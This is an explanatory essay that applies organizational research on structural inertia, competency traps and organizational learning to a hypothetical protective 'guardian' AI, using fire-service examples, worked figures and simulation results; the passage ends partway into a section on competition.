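# Structural Inertia and Competency Traps as Risks for Protective AI

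## Protective AI and hazards of an unfamiliar kind

Structural inertia and competency traps are two explanations from organizational research for why an organization that does its usual work very well can do badly when the work changes. Suppose people one day give an advanced AI system the job of protecting humanity from catastrophe, and it becomes very good at stopping the kinds of threat its builders had in mind. Would that success make it less able to stop other kinds of threat?

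The claim that a highly practised protector is "worse placed" against an unfamiliar threat is examined here as a comparison with a less practised protector. On this reading, the highly practised one would do worse because practice had made it lose something that the new threat requires. This is a stronger claim than saying that it would do worse at an unfamiliar task than at a familiar one, which is true of almost anyone and needs no theory to explain it.

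### What a guardian is

Here, a guardian means one or more advanced AI systems meant to protect humanity from catastrophic hazards. Nobody has built one, but several writers have described something like it. AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, that would restrain dangerous technologies for up to 200 years while humanity worked out how to advance safely. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and counts a friendly superintelligent machine as one possible kind. Physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* includes a "protector god", which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes as a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that intervenes only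 in ways that leave people feeling in control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash among the heads of AI companies over how much power AI systems should have. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported the reply of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. That argument is about who should govern. Even if everyone agreed that a guardian should govern, the question of whether it would cope with an unfamiliar hazard would remain.

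### A fire service and its first chemical fire

For a guardian, a known hazard is a threat of a type that its makers built, trained or tested it against. Any other type of threat is a novel hazard. For a town fire service that has fought house fires for decades, a house fire is a known hazard and sodium metal burning in a warehouse is a novel one. Water puts out a burning house, but it reacts with sodium to give off hydrogen, which can explode.

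The definition depends on the type of hazard, so a house fire twice the size of any before it is still a known hazard. It can be hard to tell at the time where one type ends and the next begins, since the warehouse fire looks like any other fire from the street. An extreme case is another of Tegmark's scenarios in Conn's list, a "gatekeeper" AI whose sole goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence and which otherwise interferes as little as possible. Another superintelligence is its only known hazard. Any other catastrophe would be novel to it, and might not be something it is meant to prevent.

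People trust the fire service because it is reliable and accountable. Reliability means low variance in the quality and timing of what an organization delivers, which is different from a high average. A service whose engines always arrive in eight or nine minutes is more reliable than one that averages seven but occasionally takes twenty-five. Accountability is the capacity to document how the organization used its resources and to reconstruct how it reached its decisions. After a fire goes badly, the service can show an inquiry who sent which crew into which building, and on what information. People would presumably very much want both qualities in a protective AI.

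In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organization theorist James March (1991) observed that as people standardize work and learn techniques, both the time a task takes and the quality of the result vary less. This should help a protector, since the worst incidents do most of the damage, but the variance is measured only over incidents that have already happened. A fire crew that has fought a thousand house fires well has given very little evidence of how it would handle a sodium fire.

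### Two theories of why organizations fail to change

The first body of theory, organizational ecology, began with a 1977 article by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. Most theorists at the time explained the fit between organizations and their surroundings by adaptation, in which managers look for threats and opportunities, choose a strategy and adjust the structure to suit. Hannan and Freeman did not deny that this happens, but they doubted that it explains most of the variety among organizations. They proposed studying whole populations of organizations, roughly as biologists study species. Singh and Lumsden (1990) reviewed the work that followed in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*. They summarized its main tenet as the claim that organizations face strong pressures against change after their founding, so populations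 of them change mostly through births and deaths.

Suppose a country's fire services were private firms, and over fifty years they became, on the whole, good at handling chemical fires. On the adaptation view, the old firms retrained. On the ecological view, most of the improvement came from new firms that had chemical training from the start and replaced old firms that closed.

Hannan and Freeman listed eight obstacles to change that help explain why the old firms would not simply retrain. Four are internal, and the fire service can illustrate them. The firm has sunk its money into pumps and ladders that are little use for other work. Its chief hears only part of what the crews see. A reorganization takes budget and rank away from particular people at once, while its benefits come later and to the firm as a whole. Finally, long-agreed procedures give opponents of change a respectable argument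 and keep some options from being considered at all. Few research universities, Hannan and Freeman remarked, would respond to falling enrolment by giving up teaching.

The other four obstacles come from outside the organization. Laws and taxes make it hard to enter or leave a line of work. Information about the surroundings is hardest to get when they are unstable, which is when an organization most needs it. A firm that acts out of character loses public support. The last obstacle is collective rationality, because a strategy that makes sense for one firm may stop working when all its competitors adopt it.

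The 1977 article argued its case without empirical evidence, as AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* notes, but a great deal of research followed. *Research*, Hannan's survey of his own career, lists long-run studies of car makers, banks, labour unions, newspapers, restaurants and other populations. These studies usually measure the failure rate, the chance per unit of time that an organization ceases to exist. This rate is hard to interpret. An early study by Freeman, Hannan and Glenn Carroll found that failure rates decline with age, and many replications agreed. When a later study by Hannan and two other colleagues accounted for how organizations change in size as they age, it found that failure rates rose with age.

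Organizational ecologists say an organization has structural inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. Inertia is therefore relative. A fire service that needs ten years to rework its procedures is inert in a town where industry turns over every three years, but not in one that has barely changed in decades. An inert organization can still change in some ways. Hannan and Freeman's claim applies most strongly to an organization's core features, which they listed as its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. The fire service can repaint its engines in a week, but it would take far longer to replace water as the basis of its work or to change who gives orders at a fire. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman went further and argued that selection itself produces inertia, because the reliable and accountable organizations that survive best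 are also the hardest to change.

If populations adapt to new conditions mainly by replacing their members, as the replacement thesis holds, then a sole guardian lacks the main remedy because it has no population around it. Bostrom made a similar observation about singletons. When one state among many stagnates, others may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and ideas may arrive from abroad. A singleton that went bad would have no such outside help. For this reason, he suggested that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. He also thought that some singletons might be as rigid as a large human bureaucracy, but that it was a mistake to assume all would be. The ecological argument therefore does not settle whether a sole guardian would be rigid, but it does imply that rigidity would be more harmful in a sole guardian than in one among many.

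The second body of theory concerns how organizations learn from experience, and much of it goes back to March and his colleagues. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as learning when they turn inferences from their history into routines, which include rules, procedures, technologies and the beliefs that go with them. Routines outlast the people who made them. A recruit to the fire service learns to aim water at the base of the flames without having seen the fires that the lesson came from, and so may not know where it stops applying.

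March divided an organization's activities into exploitation and exploration. Exploitation is using and refining what already works, such as holding another evening of hose drill. Exploration is trying or looking for alternatives of unknown value, such as spending that evening at the chemical works, asking what is in the tanks. Both draw on the same crews and hours. The hose drill will show results at the next house fire, probably within days, whereas the visit may never prove useful, or may do so once in twenty years, after the officer who arranged it has retired. March argued that this difference in the certainty and speed of feedback tilts organizations towards exploitation without anyone deciding that it should.

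Statisticians model this kind of choice as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. The chooser picks repeatedly among several options and learns an option's payoff only by picking it. The fire service learns how well foam works by using it, but each time it tries foam, it gives up the chance to use water on that fire. March noted that the problem can be complicated by new options and by payoffs that shift over time or depend on what others choose. Turbulence is the rate at which the right action or belief changes as the environment changes. It is low in a town of brick houses and higher once people start keeping large batteries in their garages.

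A competency trap is one result of this kind of learning. The service keeps using water where foam would be better, because its crews have practiced with water for so long that they get better results with it than with foam, which they have hardly used.

Based on structural inertia theory, an observer would expect the fire service to change too little. In a competency trap, the service might change constantly and improve, but only at hose work. A competency trap is harder to spot from outside because every performance figure is going up.

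### Goals, methods and beliefs

Calling a protective AI "rigid" could mean that it cannot change its goals, its methods, or its beliefs about which hazards exist.

Nobody wants the fire service to reconsider whether it should save lives when it encounters burning sodium. Makers of a guardian may want fixed goals for the same reason, and Goertzel's sketch included a strong inhibition against the system modifying the goals its programmers gave it. He considered the objection that this would make a mistake in the goals permanent. His partial answer was to also require the system to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, though he admitted that it might misread that instruction too. Fixed goals therefore carry a risk of their own, but they may be what the makers intend. The danger discussed here comes from the other two.

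A guardian AI that cannot change its methods may recognize that a threat is new and still have only its old response. Goertzel deliberately accepted a little of this rigidity in his sketch, which includes an inhibition against the system rapidly modifying its own general intelligence. He considered the lost improvement acceptable for a limited time.

Rigid beliefs are harder to notice. The fire service may own dry powder for burning metal and still use water because the call came in as a "warehouse fire" and nobody asked what was in the warehouse. Organizations are prone to such rigidity. In March's computer model, an organization's members and its official doctrine learn from each other until they agree on every point, after which their beliefs stay fixed "regardless of changes in reality". Levitt and March cite research in which people who favour a policy interpret its failure as a sign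 that the organization has not pursued it hard enough, just as firefighters who favour water would respond to its failure by sending for more.

Someone asked Goertzel how his system would recognize a new technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. He replied that the system would be far more intelligent than the people it supervised, like a bright person watching over the projects of a room full of chimps. That is a fair reply if the difficulty is understanding what those people are doing, but it is weaker if the trouble starts somewhere the supervisor has no reason to look.

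Whether a guardian's list of hazards is a goal or a belief also depends on how its makers word the goal. If they tell it to protect people from catastrophe, the list of possible catastrophes is a belief, and it can grow. If they tell it to prevent a second superintelligence, as with the gatekeeper, the list is part of the goal and is fixed along with it. This matters more the longer the guardian serves, because a list from the first day becomes less likely to remain adequate. Goertzel had 200 years in mind, and *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a journal paper on the same proposal, also considers a system that would forestall runaway machine intelligence forever.

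The evidence on whether a protective AI would grow rigid in its methods or beliefs is indirect. Theory can show that inertia follows from certain assumptions, and simulations can show that a proposed mechanism is enough to produce it, but neither can show that real organizations work that way. Statistics on real organizations can show whether those that change fail more often, though the ones that change may already have been in trouble. Case histories can trace the process inside one organization, usually one chosen because it failed. Experiments can isolate a cause, but in tasks much smaller than those a protective AI would face. Experiments on neural networks at least study the kind of system engineers might use to build one.

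## Theory: why selection for reliability favours organizations that resist change

In 1977, Hannan and Freeman treated the obstacles to change as facts about organizational life. In their 1984 article, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, they derived resistance to change from reliability and accountability, two qualities that almost everyone wants an organization to have. They numbered their premises and conclusions, which makes it fairly easy to find where the argument could fail.

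### From reliability to inertia

The theory starts from the puzzle of why organizations exist. A few skilled people who come together for a single job can often do it faster and more cheaply than a permanent body with offices and a payroll. But they cannot guarantee that they will do it equally well next month, or provide a proper record of how they did it. On a good night, a crowd of capable neighbours might put out a house fire sooner than the fire service would, but the town pays for a fire service because it does not want to depend on who happens to be at home.

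Hannan and Freeman thought that clients often value predictability above efficiency, and that courts, investors and regulators demand accountability just as strongly. Their Assumption 1 is that selection in modern societies favours highly reliable and accountable organizations. Organizations that are less so lose customers, money or legal standing, and more of them close. An organization can be accountable in this sense even when its decision was wrong, provided it had a sensible procedure and can show that people followed it.

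Assumption 2 is that both qualities require a structure that the organization continually reproduces. The night shift has different people from the day shift, but it must keep the same posts, chain of command and procedures. If the crews had to agree each evening on who was in charge, response times would vary with how long that took, and no inquiry could later work out who had decided what.

Assumption 3 is that a highly reproducible structure generates strong resistance to change. A structure is easy to reproduce when its members take it for granted and follow standard routines without reconsidering them. This saves a great deal of effort every day, but anyone who wants to reconsider the arrangements has to overcome habits that nobody has had to defend for years.

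The three assumptions imply Theorem 1, which states that selection favours organizations whose structures have high inertia. In this argument, competition produces inertia because inertia accompanies the qualities that keep organizations alive, though people usually describe it as a defect that competition should remove.

This can happen without any organization becoming more rigid. Suppose a country has 1,000 private fire services. Half are rigid but dependable, and 2% of these fail each year. The other half are flexible but erratic, and 5% fail each year. No service changes type and no new ones open. After twenty years, about 334 rigid services and 179 flexible ones are left, so the rigid share has risen from 50% to 65%. After fifty years it is above 80%. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later proved more generally that in a closed population of organizations,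 selection raises the median level of inertia over time.

### Five years to reorganize

Inertia is relative to how fast an organization's environment changes. A safety regulator that needs five years to reorganize is not inert if the industry it oversees changes fundamentally only every thirty years, because after five years of catching up it is reasonably well suited to its work for the next twenty-five.

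If the industry changes every three years, a regulator that starts a five-year reorganization at the first shift will finish two years after the second. Its new structure will be designed for conditions that no longer hold, and the third shift will be a year away. This regulator is inert, even though its staff may have been reorganizing without a break. It could also have become inert without changing at all, because the industry sped up.

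A later paper, *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, measures inertia without reference to the environment. It represents an organization as a list of features and counts how many differ from one period to the next. The organization has age-related inertia if the largest number of features it *could* change in one period falls as it gets older. In practice, this limit is hard to observe because an organization may change less than it could. A fire service that has kept the same procedures for ten years may have lost the ability to alter them or may have had no reason to, and an observer cannot tell which until a reason arises.

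### The core, and the rules for switching

Hannan and Freeman roughly ranked the four core features from most to least resistant to change: stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They chose these features because an organization relies on them to obtain resources and justify its existence. In their example, a university changes its textbooks all the time without objection, but replacing a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training would be extraordinarily difficult. The curriculum determines how the university divides its money among departments and what kind of place its members think it is.

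One objection to Assumption 2 is that when the work varies, a reliable *result* may need a varied response. A fire service that treats burning sodium exactly as it treats a burning house has a reproducible structure but will get unreliable results.

Hannan and Freeman answered that organizations keep a repertoire of routines and switch between them. An organization with a large repertoire can look flexible, but its rules for switching remain inert. The fire service that owns dry powder and still uses water may be inert in this way. Its dispatcher might work from a printed card that assigns a procedure to each kind of call. If the card still assigns water to "warehouse fire", adding a procedure for burning metal will make no difference. Counting a protector's methods would therefore be a poor way to predict how it would respond to a novel hazard.

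This answer meets the objection but weakens the theory somewhat. Rules for switching can be more or less adaptable, and a dispatcher who asks "What is in the building?" has a better rule than one who only reads the card. Reliability requires some stable rule, but that rule need not be crude.

Assumption 3 also depends on how the organization reproduces its structure. People do so through habit and mutual expectation, which change slowly. A computer program can be copied exactly and then replaced overnight, so it is an open question whether the assumption would hold for a guardian.

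### Age, size and starting again

Hannan and Freeman also assumed that structures become more reproducible as organizations get older. From this they derived two more theorems, that inertia rises with age and that failure rates fall with age. The second gives a reason for what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe had called the liability of newness in 1965. People in a new organization are learning unfamiliar jobs, often among strangers, and suppliers and clients have little reason yet to trust them. Later results on size and age showed that studies of failure rates by age disagree, so the second theorem has weaker support than it seemed to have in 1984.

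The claim that inertia rises with age can mean two things. In the example of the 1,000 fire services, the survivors become more rigid on average over the years, though each service stays as rigid as it was. *Age-Related Structural Inertia* observes that the selection argument requires only this change in the average. Other explanations hold that each organization becomes more rigid as it ages. An old organization has solved more problems and stored more of the solutions as procedures, and it has more outside ties that it would have to break to change.

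*Age-Related Structural Inertia* adds an explanation based on how long members have been exposed to existing arrangements. People who have lived with an arrangement for a long time are more likely to oppose changing it. A new organization has no long-serving members, and even with steady turnover the typical length of service rises for a while after the founding. As it rises, resistance grows and change slows, so arrangements last longer and members have more time to get used to them. In the paper's model, this loop is enough to make the maximum speed of change decline. Unlike selection, the process doesn't require rivals, so it could also affect a sole guardian as it ages.

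Although Hannan and Freeman assumed that larger organizations have more inertia, they did not conclude that small ones are better at changing. A small organization is more likely to attempt a change, but it has fewer reserves and so may be more likely to die in the attempt.

Hannan and Freeman argued that changing an organization's core lowers its reliability during the reorganization and brings back the liability of newness, the higher risk of failure that new organizations face. Staff have new jobs to learn, old working relationships no longer apply, and clients who trusted the previous organization have to decide whether they trust this one. As a result, having survived for years no longer protects the organization much.

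Suppose an established fire service has a 2% chance of failing each year. It rebuilds itself around chemical fires, and its chance of failing jumps to 10%, then drops to 8%, 6%, 4% and 2% over the next four years. After that, the new structure proves better than the old one and the rate settles at 1%. The service needs about twenty-one years at this lower rate to make up for the extra risk it ran in the first five. If the work changes again before then, it would have had a better chance of surviving by staying as it was.

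### How one change sets off others

Hannan and Freeman (1984) assumed that a reorganization becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, and that complex organizations take longer to reorganize. In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) set out to derive both claims from a model of how the parts of an organization constrain each other. The older theory's restriction to four core features now seemed "unfounded" to them, and they noted that researchers testing the theory had counted a very wide variety of features as core.

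Their replacement starts from a single change. For example, headquarters introduces a new rule, and the training school's courses, which complied with the old rule, now violate it. When the school changes its courses, the stations' duty rosters, which assumed the old ones, stop working. Each unit looks for a fix close at hand and takes the first one that solves its own problem, which may well create a problem for another unit. By then, undoing the original change is often very hard.

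Some of the trouble comes from rules that everyone has forgotten. An organization may have a rule of the form "if A, then B", where A has not been true for decades. If a reorganization makes A true again, people discover they are breaking a rule they did not know they had.

General Motors went through something like this after 1920, when it adopted a decentralized structure and then had to change its product policy, coordination and finance to match. Alfred Sloan, who headed the company, wrote that no one could have logically deduced the eventual arrangements from the plan. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the company survived the disruption partly because its competitors, including Ford, were making large mistakes. A protective AI that is the only safeguard against a hazard could not count on the hazard being similarly weakened while the AI reorganized.

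Let *p* be the probability that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit that it directly constrains. The change then reaches a unit two steps away with probability *p*². The *centrality* of a unit is the sum of these terms over every path leading out from it, which equals the expected number of forced changes if the cascade starts there. The *intricacy* of the organization, *I*, is the average centrality of its units. Its *viscosity*, *v*, is the time a unit typically takes to resolve a forced change. If a change is equally likely to start in any unit, the expected total time that units spend reorganizing is *v* × *I*.

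Hannan and colleagues compare three ways of connecting three units. In the example below, the units are a fire service's headquarters, training school and stations, *p* is one half, and *v* is twelve months. The totals add up the months each unit spends reorganizing, so a month in which two units reorganize counts twice.

| Design | Who constrains whom | Centrality of headquarters | Expected total if headquarters starts the change | Expected total if any unit may start it |
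|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Headquarters constrains the school and the stations | 2*p* | 12 months | 4 months |
| Chain | Headquarters constrains the school, which constrains the stations | *p* + *p*² | 9 months | 5 months |
| Tangled | Headquarters constrains both, and the school also constrains the stations | 2*p* + *p*² | 15 months | 7 months |

The tangled design is the worst on both measures, because the stations may have to adjust twice, perhaps starting the second adjustment before finishing the first. The other two designs are harder to rank because each is worse on one measure. Headquarters is more central in the flat design than in the chain for any *p* below one, although the article's prose gives the reverse order. The chain is more intricate because its middle unit can also start a cascade.

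The rest of the model connects time to survival. A unit that is reorganizing is more likely to miss opportunities, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it more likely to fail. The added risk of failure therefore grows with *v* × *I*, which reproduces the two claims of 1984. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying", a reference to early pilots who became so absorbed in a cockpit warning light that they crashed. For a fire service, the missed opportunities are fires. If each unit handles ten calls a month and reorganizing adds two percentage points to its chance of mishandling one, a change that starts at headquarters in the tangled design leads to three more mishandled calls.

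In the model, a change is major if it sets off a long cascade, so a researcher could in principle measure what is "core". A change to the organization chart can also be major, which the 1984 version had ruled out by treating such charts as fairly easy to alter. But the result is clean only because the model assumes that *p* and *v* are the same throughout an organization, and Hannan and colleagues describe those assumptions as temporary conveniences. The model also implies that the risk of failure rises for as long as the reorganization lasts, whereas most studies of real populations have found a jump followed by a decline. Hannan and colleagues suspect that this is because the studies do not record when a reorganization ends.

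### What limited foresight adds

One reason sensible managers start dangerous reorganizations is that they cannot see what the change will involve. Hannan and colleagues call an organization *opaque* when the people who initiate a change have limited foresight about how the organization's units are connected. These people will underestimate how long the change will take and what it will cost, so they will go ahead with changes that a better-informed manager would have refused.

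Something similar happened to Xerox in 1999. The company was profitable and had no close rival in high-end copiers when it merged thirty-six billing centres into three and, at the same time, moved 15,000 sales staff from regional teams to teams organized by industry. Billing errors multiplied, and the sales staff spent their days fixing them instead of meeting their new customers. Within eighteen months the recently appointed chief executive had lost the job.

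The error can be large even in a tiny organization. In the tangled fire service from the earlier example, a change that may start anywhere leads to an expected seven months of reorganizing. Suppose the chief foresees only half of the forced changes, and each unforeseen one takes two years to put right instead of one because nobody has planned for it. The chief would then expect three and a half months of reorganizing, when the correct estimate is ten and a half.

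Inertia protects an organization from this kind of mistake. A service that cannot easily act on its chief's plans will miss the good ones, but it will also avoid those that looked good only because the chief could not foresee their consequences. This is a natural way to understand the theorems in *The evolution of inertia*, in which selection favours inertia more strongly as intricacy and opacity increase. In the same article, this selection pressure weakens as an organization's culture accepts fewer structures.

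If the case for inertia rests partly on organizations misjudging the consequences of change, as these theorems suggest, it is weaker for an agent with unusually good foresight. But the basic cascade model does not assume any ignorance. Even if the chief of the tangled service foresaw every forced change, reorganizing would still take seven months, and fires would break out during that time. Better foresight would remove the extra three and a half months. To shorten the seven, the chief would have to loosen the connections between the units or speed up their adjustment.

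### When the environment changes fast

Logicians have translated the 1984 argument into formal language and checked its proofs. According to Hannan and colleagues, this work filled some gaps and established that the main arguments are sound. The premises may still be wrong, and the conclusion also depends heavily on the meaning of "favours". Even if selection favours reliability and reliability brings inertia, selection may not favour inertia on balance if the inertia does enough harm.

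Inertia presumably does some harm in a changing environment. *A classification of structural inertia* (2018) gives the usual view among ecologists that inert firms are more likely to fail when the environment changes because they cannot keep pace with it. The example of the 1,000 fire services shows how this view can be reconciled with Theorem 1. Suppose the work occasionally changes abruptly, and 90% of the flexible services survive each shift but only 60% of the rigid ones. The rigid services have the advantage in every ordinary year, so with these figures they come out ahead overall as long as the shifts are more than about thirteen years apart. If the shifts are closer together, selection favours the flexible services and Theorem 1 fails.

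So the theorem needs a condition about turbulence that its short statement leaves out. Hannan and Freeman recognized this, arguing that changing its structure improves an organization's chance of survival only if the change is quick enough for its environment. Flexible organizations face the same problem, because the 90% figure holds only if they change in the right direction and finish in time. A fire service that has just retrained for chemical fires benefits little if the next wave of fires comes from batteries.

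Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments*, distinguish the direction, size and frequency of environmental change. They find that frequent changes of direction reduce the value of exploration and shift the advantage towards inert organizations. If that is right, flexibility would be most useful at a moderate rate of change, slow enough for a new structure to help before it is out of date. Posen and Levinthal, in *Chasing a Moving Target*, use a bandit model to examine whether environmental change makes efforts to adapt more or less valuable.

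Inertia can help an organization survive selection without making it good at protection, because selection depends only on how organizations compare with each other. Where the work changes constantly, a rigid fire service might outlast competitors that keep reorganizing and still handle most new kinds of fire badly. A town with several services to choose from can at least keep the best one. But when a catastrophe must not happen even once, being better than the alternatives may not be enough.

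Theorists of adaptation reject this picture at a more basic level. *New frontiers in strategic management of organizational change* (Nickerson and Silverman, 2009) describes the two extreme positions, that firms adapt almost without friction and that they can rarely change successfully. Hardly anyone needs to hold either position in full, and the cascade model gives a reason to expect the difficulty of change to vary between organizations, since *v* and *I* vary between them.

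The better reply from the adaptation side is that some firms prosper by changing continuously. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, write that rapid change, especially through new products, is central to the competitive strength and culture of Intel, Wal-Mart, 3M, Hewlett-Packard and Gillette. They argue against the idea that organizations go through long stable periods broken by rare upheavals, and they call the ability to change continuously "a crucial capability for survival" in industries with short product cycles.

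An ecologist can answer that a firm which brings out new products every few months may be using the same method to develop them year after year, so its core stays the same. This is often plausible, but if every successful change is judged afterwards to have been peripheral, no evidence could count against the theory. The cascade model improves on the list of four features here because it can be checked against how many other changes a product launch forces within the firm. If launches force few, the model can explain why the firm survives so much change. If they regularly set off long cascades and the firm thrives anyway, that would be evidence against the model.

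Researchers on the adaptation side use the term "dynamic capabilities" for a firm's practised ways of reconfiguring its own resources, and some of them now share a similar worry. Keller (2022) argues that in unfamiliar conditions these capabilities may stop fitting what the environment demands, and may even promote the wrong reconfiguration. For example, a fire service might review its calls every January and move crews and money towards whichever type of fire had increased most. It would be very good at changing, but it would have no procedure for a type of fire that had not yet appeared in the figures. In the January before its first sodium fire, it might well cut the budget for dry powder, which is used to put out such fires.

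## Simulations: how learning from success narrows search

A fire service learns from experience when it shifts its budget each year towards the types of fire it has had most often. Theorists have used worked examples and computer simulations to study how much harm such learning can do by itself, in an organization with no office politics, sunk costs or rivals.

### A better procedure that never gets practice

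Levitt and March began by observing that procedures improve with use. Research on aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The *n*th airframe cost roughly *C*₁ × *n*⁻ᵃ, where *C*₁ is the cost of the first one and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of *n* cuts the cost by about a fifth. An organization therefore gets better at the procedure it is using while it is still learning which procedure works best, so when it compares the results of different procedures, it is partly comparing how much it has practised each one.

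Suppose a fire service can choose between two procedures. Procedure A can score at most 60 points per fire, and the crews have mastered 90% of it, so it now scores 54. Procedure B can score up to 100, but the crews have mastered only 40% of it, so it now scores 40. Each use of a procedure closes a tenth of the gap between its current score and its maximum.

| Fire | A pays | B would pay | Gain from having switched to B |
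|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 40.0 | −14.0 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 46.0 | −8.6 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 51.4 | −3.7 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 56.3 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 60.6 | +4.6 |
| 6 | 56.5 | 64.6 | +8.1 |
| 7 | 56.8 | 68.1 | +11.3 |
| 8 | 57.1 | 71.3 | +14.2 |

Switching to B loses the service about 26 points over the first three fires. The service recovers that by the eighth fire, and in the long run it gains almost 40 points per fire. But a learner that always picks the option with the higher current score chooses A, which scores 54 to B's 40. At the next fire A scores 54.6, while B is still at 40 because it has had no practice. The learner never switches, and its results improve every time. The trap also becomes harder to leave, since after twenty more fires with A, switching would lose about 44 points over four fires.

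A learner that looked eight fires ahead would switch, provided it already knew what B could do. Some shortsighted learners would switch too. Levitt and March noted that the old procedure is unlikely to last if the new one has far more potential. In the example, if B could yield more than 135 at full mastery, it would beat 54 even at 40% mastery, and the service would switch at once.

Fast learning can help or hurt. If each use closed three tenths of the gap, B would overtake A at the second fire, and switching would lose only 14 points. Levitt and March concluded that the trap is less likely when an organization learns quickly *within* a new procedure, but more likely when it learns quickly *among* procedures, because it then settles on an early favourite before it has tried the others enough. Knowing only that a protective AI learned quickly would not be enough to predict which effect to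 expect.

### Short-sighted learning

In *The Myopia of Learning*, Levinthal and March (1993) described the competency trap as part of a wider pattern. Learning favours what is close at hand, so organizations tend to neglect the long run, the larger system they belong to, and their failures.

Their example of neglecting the long run is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T and then had to shut its factory for a long time to change over to the Model A. They thought power could have a similar effect. A firm that can impose its standards on customers and suppliers has little need to adapt to them, so its ability to adapt weakens. This seems a particular danger for a guardian, since one powerful enough to suppress any technology it found awkward would get very little practice at coping with them.

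Organizations neglect the larger system because one pays for an experiment and others can copy the result. Each does best by letting the others experiment, but if they all do this, there is nothing new to copy. A group of guardians might have the same problem. A sole guardian would have nobody to copy, but it would keep the full benefit of whatever it discovered, so the analogy with firms gives less reason for worry here.

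The neglect of failures matters most for protection. As an organization settles into work it is good at, it fails less often and so has fewer failures to learn from. Levinthal and March thought experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because hardly any of them ever experience a disaster. Suppose a type of plant has a 3% chance of disaster each year. About 54% of such plants will run for twenty years without one, and their staff will have perfect records even though the plants are dangerous.

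Levitt and March described a related problem they called superstitious learning. When times are very good, only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so an organization comes to associate success with whatever it was doing. After a decade with few threats, a guardian could wrongly credit many of its routines with keeping people safe.

Organizations can also explore too much. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization tries a new idea, gets a poor result, drops it and tries another. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones do badly until people have practised them. The fire service would fall into this trap if it tried B once, got 40 points, and moved on to C.

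### A manual and its readers

March's 1991 model has fifty learners, all members of one organization, who disagree on thirty questions about reality. The computer randomly picks +1 or −1 as the right answer to each question. Each member starts with a random belief about every question, which can be +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organization also has a "code" of official beliefs, which starts with no opinion on anything. In a fire service, one question might be whether water is safe on burning metal, and the code would be the training manual.

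In every round, members learn from the manual, and the manual is revised based on members' answers. When a member disagrees with an answer in the manual, the member adopts the manual's answer with probability *p*₁, the rate of socialization. Only members who currently have more right answers than the manual can influence it. If those in this group who disagree with the manual on a question outnumber the rest of the group by *k*, the manual's answer changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ. With *p*₂ at 0.5 and *k* at 3, that probability is 87.5%.

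Nobody in the model observes reality directly. Members improve only by copying the manual, which is updated only from the beliefs of the better-informed members, including their mistaken ones. March ran the simulation 80 times at each setting and averaged the results.

The members' beliefs eventually match the manual completely, and then learning stops. The final beliefs are most accurate if members adopt the manual's beliefs slowly while the manual is quickly updated from theirs. Only people who disagree with the manual can correct it, so a service that trains every recruit to believe it within a week loses its source of corrections. The damage is limited while the right answers stay fixed. In the averages that March plotted, the final share of correct beliefs is always between 70% and 100%.

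March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners ends up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. The slow learners contribute most of the improvement, but the fast learners get most of the benefit along the way, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

The damage is much greater when the answers change. March let each right answer flip with probability *p*₄ = 0.02 per round, or about three flips every five rounds. With no change of membership, the manual grew more accurate for a while and then decayed until it was no better than chance. At this rate, a manual that is 90% correct when everyone agrees and learning stops will on average be 70% correct after seventeen rounds and 55% correct after fifty, when tossing coins would give 50%. Nobody in the service can notice the decline, because everyone's beliefs match the manual.

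Turnover prevented this collapse. When each member had a probability *p*₃ = 0.1 of leaving in any round, newcomers with random beliefs replaced about five of the fifty members per round, and the manual's knowledge stayed at a moderate level indefinitely. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they disagreed with the manual and some of them happened to be right.

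March warned that the benefit of turnover would shrink significantly if recruits already resembled the manual, which is a reason to doubt that resetting copies of an AI to an earlier state would work as well as real turnover. Turnover also lowers the average member's knowledge, and where members learn slowly from the manual, it makes the manual worse too. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) finds that even when reality is stable, the best turnover rate varies sharply with learning speeds. It is zero if the manual is updated quickly from better-informed members, and as high as possible if the manual is updated slowly and members learn quickly from it.

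The model makes the generous assumption that the manual is always updated from the members who have more right answers, even though nobody observes reality. A real fire service can roughly identify such people for house fires, because their fires go out. For a kind of fire that has never happened, it has no results to judge them by and may learn from the wrong people.

### Finishing first and avoiding last

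March's article contains a second model, about competition, in which an organization's performance on any occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Learning usually raises the average and reduces the variance. March asked when this combination helps an organization beat *N* rivals.

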